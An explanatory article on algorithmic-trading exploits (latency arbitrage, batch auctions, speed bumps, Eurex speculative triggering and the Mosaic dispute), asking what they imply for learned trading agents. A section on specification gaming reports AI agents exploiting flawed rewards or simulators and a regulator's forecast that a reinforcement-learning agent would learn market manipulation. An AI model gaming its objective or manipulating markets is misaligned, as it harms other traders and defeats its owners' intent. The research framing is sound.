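# What algorithmic trading failures show about learned agents that exploit quirks of their environment

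## Exchanges, trading programs and exploits

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to choose, send and cancel orders for shares, futures, currencies and other assets. Such a program usually makes or saves money by predicting prices, by being ready to buy or sell when others want to trade quickly, or by executing large orders at low cost. Some programs have instead profited because a rule of the exchange, a fault in its software or a habit of other trading programs rewarded behavior that nobody meant to reward. An environment quirk is a feature of this kind, and an exploit is a strategy, legal or not, whose profit depends on one.

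People designed most of the exploits on record in real markets. Researchers have also trained programs that find profitable tricks by trial and error, mostly in simulated markets. It is an open question whether the human-designed exploits are relevant to programs that learn, and asking it properly requires some knowledge of how an exchange works.

### How an order becomes a trade

More than half of the world's financial markets, according to Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, bring buyers and sellers together through a limit order book. This is the exchange's list of unfilled buy and sell orders, each with a price and a quantity. A small one, for an invented share, might look like this:

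| Order | Side | Price | Shares | Time of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Sell | $10.03 | 400 | 9:30:02 |
| B | Sell | $10.02 | 500 | 9:30:07 |
| A | Sell | $10.02 | 300 | 9:30:04 |
| D | Buy | $10.00 | 600 | 9:30:01 |
| E | Buy | $9.99 | 800 | 9:30:03 |

The bid is the highest price a buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price a seller will take. If the bid is $10.00 and the ask is $10.02, the spread between them is two cents. The midpoint, $10.01, often serves as "the price".

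Now a buyer sends an order for 1,000 shares at no more than $10.03 to the matching engine, the exchange's program that receives orders, ranks them and pairs buyers with sellers. Under price-time priority, the best price trades first and, at equal prices, the earliest order trades first. The buyer therefore gets A's 300 shares before B's 500, because A's order came first, even though B's is larger. The remaining 200 shares come from half of C's order at $10.03, the next price and still within the buyer's limit. Each trade happens at the price of the order already waiting in the book, so the buyer pays $10,022 rather than the maximum of $10,030. The ask is now $10.03, and the midpoint has risen by half a cent, which is the order's price impact.

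If the buyer had set the limit at $10.02 instead, the engine would have filled 800 shares and placed the other 200 in the book as a buy order at $10.02, which would then be the bid. An order can therefore change the information everyone else trades on just by waiting in the book. Traders can also cancel any order before it executes, as *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) notes.

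Ranking rules vary, and the differences matter to frequent traders. CME Group, which runs large American futures exchanges, publishes its rules in *Supported Matching Algorithms*. Under its price-time rule, an order goes to the back of the queue if its owner raises the quantity, changes the price or changes the account number. Other CME products use a pro-rata rule, which divides an incoming order among the waiting orders in proportion to their size. In one of the exchange's examples, 50 contracts remain for three orders of 25, 50 and 10. Each order gets 50 times its share of the 85 contracts ordered, rounded down, which gives 14, 29 and 5. The two left over go to the earliest order. Traders therefore benefit from ordering early under the price-time rule and from placing large orders under the pro-rata rule, whatever the asset is worth.

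### Market makers and speed

A market maker is a trader who quotes both a buying and a selling price and earns the spread. If one firm owned both A and D in the table, and other traders filled 300 shares of each, it would make two cents a share, or six dollars. According to Gould and colleagues, the firm risks ending up with shares it does not want and repeatedly trading with people who know more than it does.

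Delay makes the second risk worse. Suppose public news makes the share worth $10.10. Order A still offers 300 shares at $10.02, so its owner has to cancel it before another trader buys them at that price. Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's or exchange's response to it. Latency arbitrage is profiting by trading on a quote before its owner can update it to reflect public news. CME Group tells its customers that a program gains time by running on a server closer to the exchange's matching equipment.

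High-frequency trading firms rely on very low latency. The Dutch financial markets regulator, AFM, studied a sample of them in 2022 and reported the results in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. The firms in the sample mostly made markets or practised arbitrage over extremely short horizons.

### Who chooses the action

The same study gives pseudocode for a program that buys a share if it expects the price to be higher a second from now. Such programs differ in how they form that expectation. In a program with hand-written rules, experienced traders pick the signals and the thresholds. For example, if the price has risen more than 1% over the past ten seconds, the program assumes it will keep rising and buys. A program with tuned parameters keeps the instruction to buy, but a statistical model fitted to past data makes the prediction, perhaps from a thousand inputs.

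A learned agent is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a person. The programmer gives it a list of possible actions, and training determines which one it takes in each state of the market. Nobody at the firm knows beforehand which actions it will take.

This difference matters a great deal for exploits. A fitted prediction can profit from a quirk that no one at the firm has noticed because, as AFM points out, a firm can add an input to its model without understanding why that input predicts anything. Other traders can also mislead such a model by disturbing the order book it reads. But unlike a learned agent, the model cannot compose a new sequence of orders, because a person wrote the action that follows each prediction.

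At the firms AFM surveyed in 2022, between 80% and 100% of the programs trading shares and futures had a machine-learning component. None used reinforcement learning, the method behind most trading agents in the research literature, though some firms said it might come into use in the near future. The sample was small and Dutch, and four years is a long time in this field. But in April 2026, AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) still described fully autonomous trading by AI agents as not widespread and typically subject to human approval. AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) found that 53% of 323 institutions used AI or aimed to within a year, mainly to analyse data and process information, and ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, refers to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading. Neither statement distinguishes models that forecast prices from agents that choose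 their own orders, so neither shows how common such agents are.

### Profit as a reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The standard terms come from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

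For a trading agent the state might contain the order book, recent trades, and the agent's own cash and shares. The actions might be to post a buy order at one of several prices, to cancel an order, or to do nothing. A simple reward is the change in the agent's wealth. Write *c* for its cash, *q* for the number of shares it holds and *m* for the midpoint price. Wealth at time *t* is then

W(t) = c(t) + q(t) × m(t)

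and the reward for the next step is

R(t+1) = W(t+1) − W(t).

These rewards add up to the trading session's profit, which is final wealth minus initial wealth. Early in training, the agent acts more or less at random. If posting a bid at the fifth-best price in a certain state of the book has tended to come before profitable sessions, the agent does it more often when that state returns.

The formula doesn't account for why *m* moved. With the prices in the table above, an agent holding 1,000 shares receives a reward of five dollars when good news raises the midpoint by half a cent. It receives the same reward when it places a buy order at $10.01, which raises the bid by a cent and the midpoint by half a cent. The gain on paper disappears when the agent cancels the order, unless other traders have reacted in the meantime. The agent can discover by trial and error whether they react and whether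 it can sell to them before the effect fades.

An agent can learn in a live market, but its mistakes there cost real money, and most published experiments use simulators. For example, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) trained a market maker to maximise trading revenue while keeping its holdings under control, and tested it in three simulated markets, in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*. The simulated traders include some who act at random, some who respond to the imbalance between buying and selling volume in the order book, and some who respond to a smoothed version of that imbalance.

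### Specification gaming

Machine learning researchers used the term "specification gaming" well before regulators did. It means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its author did not want. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *Specification gaming* with a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by turning the block upside down instead of stacking it.

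Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of 30 such cases in 2018, gathered from several older lists, and it had roughly doubled by 2020. The phenomenon is not limited to toy robots. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines it in language models trained to reason at length, and focuses on what they do in use rather than the flaws they exploit during training.

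The Lego case is a faulty reward. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish such cases from faulty environments, where the reward may be sensible but the environment has a flaw the agent can exploit. Their example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers learned to climb on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Human players would have respected an unwritten rule against this, but a learned agent is bound only by the constraints in the code.

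Krakovna and colleagues argue that this problem can also occur outside simulators, because the deeper cause is a false assumption by the designer, and real systems rest on such assumptions too. They imagine a program for managing road traffic whose designers assumed that the routing software had no bugs. An exchange also consists of software and rules, so its designers could make similar mistakes.

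Markets complicate this idea because no single party sets all the rules. The Lego researchers wrote the reward, set up the task and judged the outcome, so the arm's behavior could conflict only with their intention. In a market, the trading firm sets the reward, the exchange writes the matching rules, and legislators decide what is lawful. An agent that exploits a quirk in the matching rules may give its owner exactly what the owner wanted, in which case it has exploited its environment without gaming its owner's specification. But if the owner also wanted to stay within the law and trained the agent on profit alone, an agent that profits from an unlawful exploit does both. This second case worries the Dutch regulator, AFM, which now calls it specification gaming. An earlier AFM study judged that a reinforcement learning agent would probably learn to manipulate a market if manipulation were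 profitable. This was a forecast based partly on conversations with academics, and AFM had found no such agent trading.

### Arbitrage, exploit, manipulation, malfunction

Accounts of trading scandals often run four things together.

| | In one line | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arbitrage | Buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it, or a close equivalent, where it is dear | Would the profit survive if every rule and program worked as its designers intended? |
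| Exploit | Profiting from a quirk in the market's rules, software or other participants | Would the profit vanish if someone repaired the quirk? |
| Unlawful manipulation | Misleading others about supply, demand or price in a way the law forbids | Did the profit need other traders to believe something false? |
| Malfunction | A program sends orders its owner never wanted, and loses money | Would the owner have switched it off at once on seeing what it was doing? |

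Some cases pass more than one test. Spoofing means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, so that others misread supply or demand. It is both an exploit and manipulation when it targets a program that mechanically follows the balance of orders in the book. Other exploits involve no deception. If a pension fund buys a large holding in regular slices, a program can detect the pattern, buy ahead of the fund and sell at the higher price. AFM treats this separately from manipulation and notes that it requires no inside information, though it raises the fund's costs. Latency arbitrage could fit either of the table's top two rows, because people disagree about whether a briefly outdated quote is a defect in the market's design or an ordinary hazard of making markets.

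A malfunction is the easiest of the four to recognise, at least afterwards. The American brokerage Knight Capital suffered one in 2012. Other firms can profit from a malfunction, because somebody takes the other side of every mistaken trade. Many existing safeguards are meant to prevent malfunctions. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), EU guidance describes pre-trade controls, which can reject an order before it reaches the market, as a defence against erroneous orders and malfunctioning systems. An exploit, however, may consist entirely of orders that look valid individually.

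The test for malfunction is especially hard to apply to learned agents because it depends on what the owner wanted. An owner who asked only for profit may have had no view about the tactic that produced it.

### From engineers to learning programs

Cases built mostly by human engineers are limited evidence about programs that learn. A documented exploit in a real market shows that the quirk existed and was profitable, and often how much it earned and for how long, but not that trial and error would have found it. An engineer can read the exchange's rulebook, or notice one strange trade and spend a week working out the reason. A learned agent can learn the exploit only if its list of actions includes the necessary orders, it hits on the right sequence often enough in training for the reward to register, and that sequence earns more reward than the ordinary trading it could learn instead.

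Simulations can show that an agent found an exploit, but the exploit may depend on a quirk that a researcher built into the simulated market by accident. An agent cannot learn to abuse the queue of orders at each price if the simulator has no queue, and it can learn tricks that would earn nothing on a real exchange if the simulator fills orders too easily. The inference between simulated and real markets is strongest when an agent, without being told to look for it, finds a quirk that human traders have profited from on a real exchange and that the simulator reproduces faithfully.

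## Trading against prices that have not yet updated

Latency arbitrage is probably the best-measured exploit in real markets, and people built the programs that carry it out. It often involves two assets whose prices nearly always move together, such as an index fund and a futures contract on the same index. When one price moves, quotes on the other are briefly out of date.

### A race, message by message

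Suppose a fund that holds the shares of the S&P 500 index trades in New York, and a futures contract on that index trades in Chicago. A market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares of the fund at $500.00 or sell 1,000 at $500.02. The futures price then jumps enough to make the fund worth $500.08.

1. The new futures price reaches New York, where all the fast firms receive it at practically the same moment. The offer at $500.02 is now stale, because it reflects the old information.
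2. The maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer. Rival programs send orders to buy at $500.02, usually immediate-or-cancel orders, which trade at once or expire.
3. The matching engine handles the messages one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, the offer disappears and the buy orders expire. If a buy order comes first, it gets the shares, and the maker receives a notice that the cancellation was too late.
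4. Market makers post new quotes around $500.08.

A successful buyer pays $500,020 for shares worth $500,080, and the market maker loses the $60 difference. Traders call this sniping. The market maker ordinarily earns half the spread, or one cent a share, so it has to trade 6,000 shares with other customers to make up the loss.

Fast equipment gives the maker only limited protection when its rivals are equally fast. Suppose the maker is one of N equally fast firms, each with the same chance of getting its message in first. The maker wins with probability 1/N and loses with probability (N−1)/N. Against one rival it loses half the races, and against nine it loses 90%. If all ten firms halve their latency, the odds don't change, but a firm that doesn't keep up will lose almost every time.

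### The argument that the exchange's design is at fault

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) attributes trading against outdated prices to two features of the modern exchange. The exchange treats time as continuous, so any lead counts, however small, and it processes messages one at a time. Both features date from trading between humans, who didn't compete over such tiny leads. Older theories explained a market maker's losses by private information, meaning that the other trader knew something the market maker didn't. Here everyone knows the same thing at the same time, but one trader can still profit because the exchange has to process someone's message first.

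Their model gives a condition for the spread, which is easiest to see by comparing the two jobs a fast firm can choose. Let *s* be the spread, λ_i the rate at which investors arrive to trade one share each, and λ_p the rate at which public news makes the price jump. Let L be the maker's average loss per jump if a rival snipes it, which is the amount by which the jump exceeds *s*/2 (or zero, if it doesn't). Then, per unit of time,

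maker's profit = λ_i × s/2 − λ_p × L × (N−1)/N

each sniper's profit = λ_p × L × 1/N

A firm can switch jobs whenever the other pays better, so in equilibrium the two profits are equal. That gives

λ_i × s/2 = λ_p × L.

For example, suppose every jump is five cents and four investors arrive for each jump. If the half-spread is *h* cents, then 4*h* = 5 − *h*, so *h* is one cent and the spread is two cents. The four investors pay four cents between them, which is what a sniper gains when the price jumps.

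The left side of the condition is everything investors pay, and the right side is the whole prize in the races. Investors therefore fund the prize, including the part that goes to the maker for being fast enough to cancel. N no longer appears in the condition, so an extra fast firm takes a share of the same prize without narrowing the spread.

Firms therefore compete by spending money to trade faster. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm must invest to stop faster rivals from trading against its outdated prices, and all of them bear the cost. In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago to save three milliseconds. Firms have since moved to microwave links and specialised hardware, and some on the German exchange Eurex began sending orders before they knew whether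 they wanted to trade.

### How to see a race

The theory didn't establish how much money was at stake. Budish and colleagues had estimated about $75 million a year for one trade, the S&P 500 future against the matching fund, but there are thousands of such pairs. Ordinary limit order book data doesn't help measure the total, because it contains only messages that changed the book. It omits failed attempts to snipe or cancel, so a race with one winner and four losers looks like a single trade.

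Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, avoided this problem by using the London Stock Exchange's message data, which include each failed request and the exchange's reply to it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the data. They cover about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days between August and October 2015, for the large companies in the FTSE 350 index. A clock timestamped the messages at the outer edge of the exchange's network, the last point at which a trader's own speed makes a difference.

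The study counts a group of messages as a race if it meets four conditions:

- At least two participants act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- At least one tries to trade against the waiting orders. The others may do the same or try to cancel.
- At least one succeeds and at least one fails.
- They act at the same time.

The last condition is the hard one to test, because no two messages arrive at exactly the same instant. The researchers checked whether the second sender could have been reacting to the first message. They added the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the fastest reaction they observed from any trader, 29 microseconds. If the second message arrived within that total, its sender couldn't yet have known the outcome of the first, and both senders were presumably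 responding to the same outside news. The researchers capped this window at 500 microseconds.

Coincidence would explain few of these races. Aquilina and colleagues found 537 a day for a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, compared with the between three and four chance pairs a day that would have occurred within 500 microseconds if messages had arrived at random at their average rate.

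### What the London races were worth

Each FTSE 100 share had about one race a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's machines reversed the order. For the average FTSE 100 share, races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day and accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

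The top six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and more than 80% of losses, as we would expect if they were closely matched. But the maker did worse than the simple formula implies. The average race had 3.3 participants within 500 microseconds. If one of them had always been an equally fast maker trying to cancel, cancellations would have won about 30% of races, but they won only about 10%. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the volume that racers took, and they tried to cancel during the race less than 8% of the time. Much of the money therefore passed from slower market participants to a few fast ones.

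The average gain per race was only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest price step the exchange allows), or roughly £2 per race in FTSE 100 shares. About a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. But total gains came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading volume, or about £42,000 for every £1 billion traded. As a share of only the volume traded outside races, they were 0.53 basis points.

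The study sets that second figure against the effective spread, meaning the gap between the price a trader pays and the midpoint, which averaged a little over three basis points. The ratio is about 17%, and this is its estimate of how much cheaper trading would be without latency arbitrage. The estimate depends on the model as well as the data, since it assumes that makers would pass on everything they saved. It also depends on how long a race may last:

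| Race window | Races per day, average FTSE 100 share | Share of all volume | Cost, basis points of all volume | Implied cut in trading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Main method | 537 | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

The wider windows capture races between firms of unequal speed, but they also make it more likely that a later sender had seen new information.

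The researchers estimated the yearly profit at stake in British shares at about £60 million. By applying the London rate to worldwide trading volume, they arrived at roughly $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for 2018. The worldwide estimate is much less reliable than the London figures because it assumes that other countries' share markets resemble London's. American trading, for instance, is split among many more venues. The estimate also leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, which would raise the total.

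Like quotes, the prices used in dark pools can go stale. A dark pool is a venue that doesn't display its orders, and it may copy its prices from a public exchange with a lag. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a finding that high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of dark-pool trades at stale reference prices. The sums seem smaller than those from stale quotes, though. An earlier British study put the potential profit in the country's dark pools at about £4.2 million a year.

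### Newer and less direct evidence

Aquilina and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2022, but its data are now eleven years old, and trading equipment has changed considerably since they were collected. More recent studies mostly rely on public data, which leave out traders who tried to trade at an outdated price but were too slow.

Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, examined four American shares, including Intel and Pfizer, from December 2023 to December 2025. The most common gap between consecutive events in the order book was about 29 microseconds, which they interpret as the time a message takes to get from the exchange to a fast trader and back. Roughly a quarter of events followed the previous one too quickly to be reactions to it. Some of these must be races, but others are unrelated orders that happened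 to arrive close together. Noble and colleagues warn that the figure only partly reflects true races, so it can't be compared with London's 22% of volume. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) has the same difficulty with American futures. It gives races as the leading explanation for orders that arrive microseconds apart, but confirming this would require order-entry times for all participants.

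Another approach is to count opportunities instead of races. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) records an opportunity whenever the midpoint rises more than a cent above the previous ask or falls more than a cent below the previous bid. The New York example qualifies, since the new midpoint of $500.08 is six cents above the old ask. This method needs only public quotes, but it doesn't show whether anyone raced or who won.

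Competition on speed appears to continue elsewhere. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studies a different, two-step arbitrage on cryptocurrency exchanges. On Binance, the most common gap between the two steps fell from 70 to 80 milliseconds to less than 10.

Simulations can leave out the losers too. The rule for sniping fits in one line of code, and a learned agent could presumably find it quickly in a simulator with stale quotes. But the agent might not earn anything in a real market, because winning depends mainly on equipment. Noble and colleagues point out that the usual simulators, which time events at random, leave out the bursts in which rivals act together and so overestimate how often a fast order gets filled. In their own simulator, a hand-written strategy loses the trade whenever another event follows too quickly to be a reaction to it.

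### The defence of fast trading

Romero's *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (2015) reports that defenders of high-frequency trading argue it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in. Research from 2011, cited in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, supports this view, finding that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Speed also helps market makers directly by letting them correct stale quotes sooner. In a model by Menkveld and Zoican, summarised in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), a faster exchange widens the spread only when news arrives often relative to how often ordinary traders arrive.

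Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading lowered trading costs, but add that most of the gain seems to have come by the mid-2000s, before the race reached microseconds. Ye, Yao and Gai found in 2013 that spreads on Nasdaq did not change when the exchange's latency fell from microseconds to nanoseconds.

The London data also show more directly whether races help the people who supply quotes. The realised spread is what a market maker keeps after the price has had a little time to move, in this case ten seconds. Market makers gained an average of about 0.2 basis points outside races and lost 1.8 in races, where even the six fastest firms lost money on their own quotes. This supports the view that sniping is a cost of making markets. It is weak evidence about fast trading in general, because the same computers that snipe also post and update quotes. The main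 disagreement is over whether a market could eliminate the races and keep the cheap automated quoting.

Aquilina and colleagues think that households need not worry about latency arbitrage when they plan their savings, but that large investors would certainly notice a 17% cut in trading costs.

### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose changing the exchange rather than restricting the traders. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange divides the day into short intervals, treats all orders that arrive within an interval as simultaneous, and matches them at a single price when the interval ends.

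Suppose the New York exchange held an auction every tenth of a second, and the futures price jumped 40 milliseconds into an interval. The maker would have 60 milliseconds to cancel its offer, even if a rival's buy order had arrived first, because nothing trades until the interval ends. A rival that is 50 microseconds faster would benefit only if the price jumped so late in the interval that the rival could still react and the maker could not. That window is 50 microseconds out of every 100,000, or 0.05% of the time.

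Even then the sniper would probably gain little. Suppose the maker fails to cancel and five firms each try to buy its 1,000 shares. At any price below $500.08, the firms want five times as many shares as are on offer, so they outbid one another until the price reaches $500.08. The maker sells at the new value, although it had asked for only $500.02. Under continuous trading, the firms would have competed on speed, and the fastest would have bought at the stale price.

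In the model, batching means that market makers no longer need to widen their spreads to cover losses from public news. They still lose to traders with private information, so the spread may stay above zero. In a submission to the American futures regulator, the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also argued that batching allows for the limits of computers, while continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast. They added that deeper order books would make small flash crashes less likely.

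Later models broadly agree but add complications. In *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020), batch auctions reduce the profits that fast firms make from information, but speed is still useful. Faster trading brings more snipers into each auction, where they compete on price, so an exchange can narrow the spread either by speeding up trading or by lengthening the interval between auctions.

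Experience with real batch auctions is harder to interpret. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years, which suggests the design can work for a national market, but it switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to incoming messages, and it requires much less change than an auction. The American exchange IEX proposed one in 2015. The Chicago Stock Exchange did so in 2016, and Cboe's EDGA exchange, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange did so in 2019.

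Whether a delay protects the maker depends on which messages the exchange delays. If it delays every message equally, the cancellation and the buy orders arrive in the same order as before, and the maker is no better off. IEX delays incoming orders and cancellations alike, by 350 microseconds. This protects only orders whose prices IEX itself adjusts to follow the wider market, because it can adjust them without the delay. An exchange can instead delay only the orders that would trade against a waiting quote and let cancellations straight through. A one-millisecond delay of this kind would give the maker in the New York example an extra millisecond to cancel.

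In the London data, such a delay would have needed to last only a few milliseconds to save most of the quotes that firms tried to cancel. Among the six fastest firms, nearly 99% of attempts to cancel a quote caught in a race came within three milliseconds of the race's start. For other firms the share was about 86%. The delay might have saved other quotes too, since many slower firms may not have tried to cancel because they already knew they had lost.

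But the maker can also use the delay to back out of trades that have nothing to do with public news. Suppose a pension fund splits a large order among several exchanges. Makers on the delayed exchange see the fund's trades elsewhere and withdraw their quotes before the rest of its order arrives. In a model by Brolley and Cimon, a delay on one exchange concentrates informed trading on the faster one, whose makers then bear more of the losses.

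Something similar seems to have happened in Canada after the exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds in 2015. The exchange exempted certain orders that only add quotes to the book. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that firms quoting on Alpha became more profitable while trading conditions across the Canadian market got worse.

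## Exploiting how an exchange counts and ranks orders

Races reward the firm whose order arrives first, so the outcome can depend on what an exchange counts as an arrival. On Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, the first few bytes of a message are enough to secure a place in line, even if the sender hasn't yet decided whether to trade. On two American exchanges run by Direct Edge, an order's place depended partly on its order type, which the exchanges' rules didn't describe accurately. In both cases, people designed the tactics that exploited the ranking, and a trader could read the rules carefully and still misjudge how the exchange would rank its orders.

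### Sending an order before deciding on it

When a trade happens on Eurex, the exchange sends its customers a packet of market data. At ten gigabits a second, each byte takes 0.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to arrive, so traders receive some parts of the packet before others. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), a set of slides from Eurex's parent company, lists what a trader learns and when. The preamble, a fixed pattern that announces a frame (the standard unit of data on an Ethernet network), arrives first. The trader then receives the data feed's address and the message's length, which is a clue to whether the message reports a trade or a new order. The price and quantity may arrive as much as 100 nanoseconds after the start.

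Speculative triggering means starting to send an order before all of this information has arrived. It is worthwhile on Eurex because of how the network handles orders. Orders from many firms meet at a switch, which passes them along a single link towards the matching engine. The switch starts forwarding a message before the rest of it has arrived, so the order whose first bytes arrive earliest reserves the link. In effect, price-time priority treats the order that started earliest as the earliest order. If one firm starts its order when it sees the preamble and another waits 100 nanoseconds for the price, the first firm's order goes ahead, even though that firm knew almost nothing when it started.

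A firm that starts sending an order early needs a way to cancel it if the data turn out to be uninteresting. *The need for speed*, an article in the trade publication Global Trading, describes programmable chips that begin an order and then cancel it by leaving it incomplete. According to Deutsche Börse, firms were also sending transactions only to reserve their place at the switch, and these transactions put a heavy load on the trading system.

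Eurex responded with discard addresses, to which firms can send messages they no longer want to reach the exchange. Eurex's *Framework to confine Speculative Triggering* (2020) set 13 July 2020 as the date for introducing them, after a postponement because of that spring's volatile markets. A message sent to a discard address gets no further than the first switch. Eurex also began to put a flag near the start of its market data packets to show whether they reported a trade or a change in the spread. A firm can read the flag while its own message is still going out and, if it doesn't want to trade, write in the discard address instead of the exchange's. With standard headers, the flag arrives about 19 nanoseconds into the incoming packet, and the destination address begins about 30 nanoseconds into the outgoing one. Even a firm that replied to the first bit therefore has about 11 nanoseconds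 to choose.

Deutsche Börse reports that the number of packets reaching the matching engines fell significantly, while the number of discarded packets has grown ever since. Eurex later added a flag showing firms whether a trade involved more than one contract, and speculative reactions to single-contract trades then dropped. These measures made speculative triggering less harmful to everyone else but didn't remove the reason for doing it.

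Eurex also limits how many frames a firm can send over each connection. It raised the per-minute limit to 600,000 in November 2023 (Eurex, 2023) and the per-second limit to 30,000 in March 2024 (Eurex, 2024). Frames sent to the discard address count toward both limits. Over any sustained period, the per-minute limit is tighter, since it allows an average of only 10,000 frames a second.

These limits matter a great deal to a firm that wants to start sending its order before the market data begin to arrive. It has to send messages blindly and hope that something happens while one of them is under way. The shortest standard frame occupies the connection for about 67 nanoseconds, including the required gap before the next one, so the connection could carry nearly 15 million frames a second. At 30,000 a second, the firm would have a frame under way about 0.2% of the time and would miss almost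 every opportunity.

### Mosaic's allegation

Mosaic Finance, a Paris trading firm, says some of its rivals got around the limit through what it calls corrupted speculative triggering. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports the claim, drawing on a court document. The rivals allegedly sent millions of malformed fragments a second over three connections. Each fragment was only the start of a frame, so it didn't count towards the 30,000. When useful market data arrived, a rival could extend its latest fragment into a real order, which would then have started before the event that prompted it.

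Mosaic puts the head start at 3.2 nanoseconds, the time it takes to send four bytes. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* gives a figure of up to 6.4 nanoseconds, from Mosaic's laboratory tests. That is exactly how long it takes to send a standard preamble, which is eight bytes long including the byte that marks its end. So the larger figure is what one would expect if a firm had already sent the whole preamble when the data arrived.

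A few nanoseconds can decide a race on Eurex. Deutsche Börse measured how often a message overtakes another that reached the same switch just before it, and found no cases where the gap was more than three nanoseconds. A lead of 3.2 nanoseconds is therefore just about enough to stay ahead. In the most active products, around ten firms react within roughly 40 nanoseconds of the fastest time the exchange's equipment allows.

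Mosaic tried the tactic itself over ten trading sessions in April and May 2024. It says its order was the first to reach the order book for German DAX index futures 28% of the time, up from 7%. If the figures are right, the tactic worked on the live exchange. But they are Mosaic's own, cover only ten days, and don't show what its rivals were doing.

The evidence about rivals is more indirect. Celent's *Déjà Queue*, a blog post by an analyst at a research firm, explains that Mosaic became suspicious after looking at reaction times published by Deutsche Börse. Over three years the fastest reactions had fallen from 20 nanoseconds to two, and some were below zero, as if a firm had responded to news before receiving it. Negative times would result from sending fragments, but also from measurement error. Stefan Schlamp, Eurex's head of quantitative analytics, attributed them to differences in cable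 length, random noise and rounding. Deutsche Börse's slides partly support his explanation, since they allow for differences of up to 1.75 nanoseconds between cables. Errors of that size could explain a reaction time slightly below zero, but less easily one of minus five nanoseconds. It would help most to know how far below zero the times went, and whether the negative ones belonged mainly to a few firms.

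Mosaic also obtained an opinion from a University of New Hampshire laboratory that the fragments did not comply with the Ethernet standard. That opinion is relevant to whether the tactic is proper, but again does not show who used it.

The claimed losses are the weakest part of the case. Mosaic extrapolated from its test to all of its strategies and estimated a loss of €75 million a year. Global Trading describes this figure in one place as Mosaic's own shortfall and in another as the loss to market participants generally. Celent reports that €75 million to €100 million a year has been diverted from well-behaved firms since 2022. Extrapolating from ten days in one futures contract to any of these totals means assuming that a better hit rate would have been worth as much in other products and that rivals wouldn't have responded.

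### Eurex's reply

Eurex denies any breach of its rules. It calls what it permits "advanced speculative triggering", and says that this accounts for a minor share of trading and that continuous monitoring has found no abuse. Jonas Ullmann, the exchange's chief operating officer, told Global Trading that Mosaic was wrong to say it had evaded the limits by sneaking corrupted data past the exchange's monitoring. In the court case, Eurex argued that a limit on frames doesn't apply to the bytes that come before a frame, because those bytes are not a frame.

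If the limit works that way, the two sides largely agree about it. Mosaic says a firm could send any number of fragments without reaching the limit, and Eurex says fragments were never subject to it. They disagree about whether firms were allowed to send them. Eurex's network guide required firms to use network protocols in an orderly way, and Mosaic argues that a stream of corrupted fragments can't meet that standard. Global Trading reports that Eurex maintained the practice was compliant as long as its monitoring did not raise an alarm. This is a weak answer to Mosaic's complaint that the monitoring couldn't count the fragments.

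Vincent Akkermans, a former developer at the trading firm Optiver who worked with early users of speculative triggering, gives some support to each side. He told Global Trading he would be surprised if an exchange failed to notice large amounts of invalid traffic, though he said he is not a network engineer. He also recalled that his colleagues knew they could make a message invalid at the last moment but believed this would break the rules. Akkermans left Optiver in 2018, before the discard address existed.

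Mosaic theorizes that Eurex has a financial motive to tolerate the tactic, because it requires three times the usual number of connections, which cost €72,000 a year each. Eurex would earn an extra €144,000 a year from each firm for each set of connections. This isn't evidence that Eurex acted on that motive.

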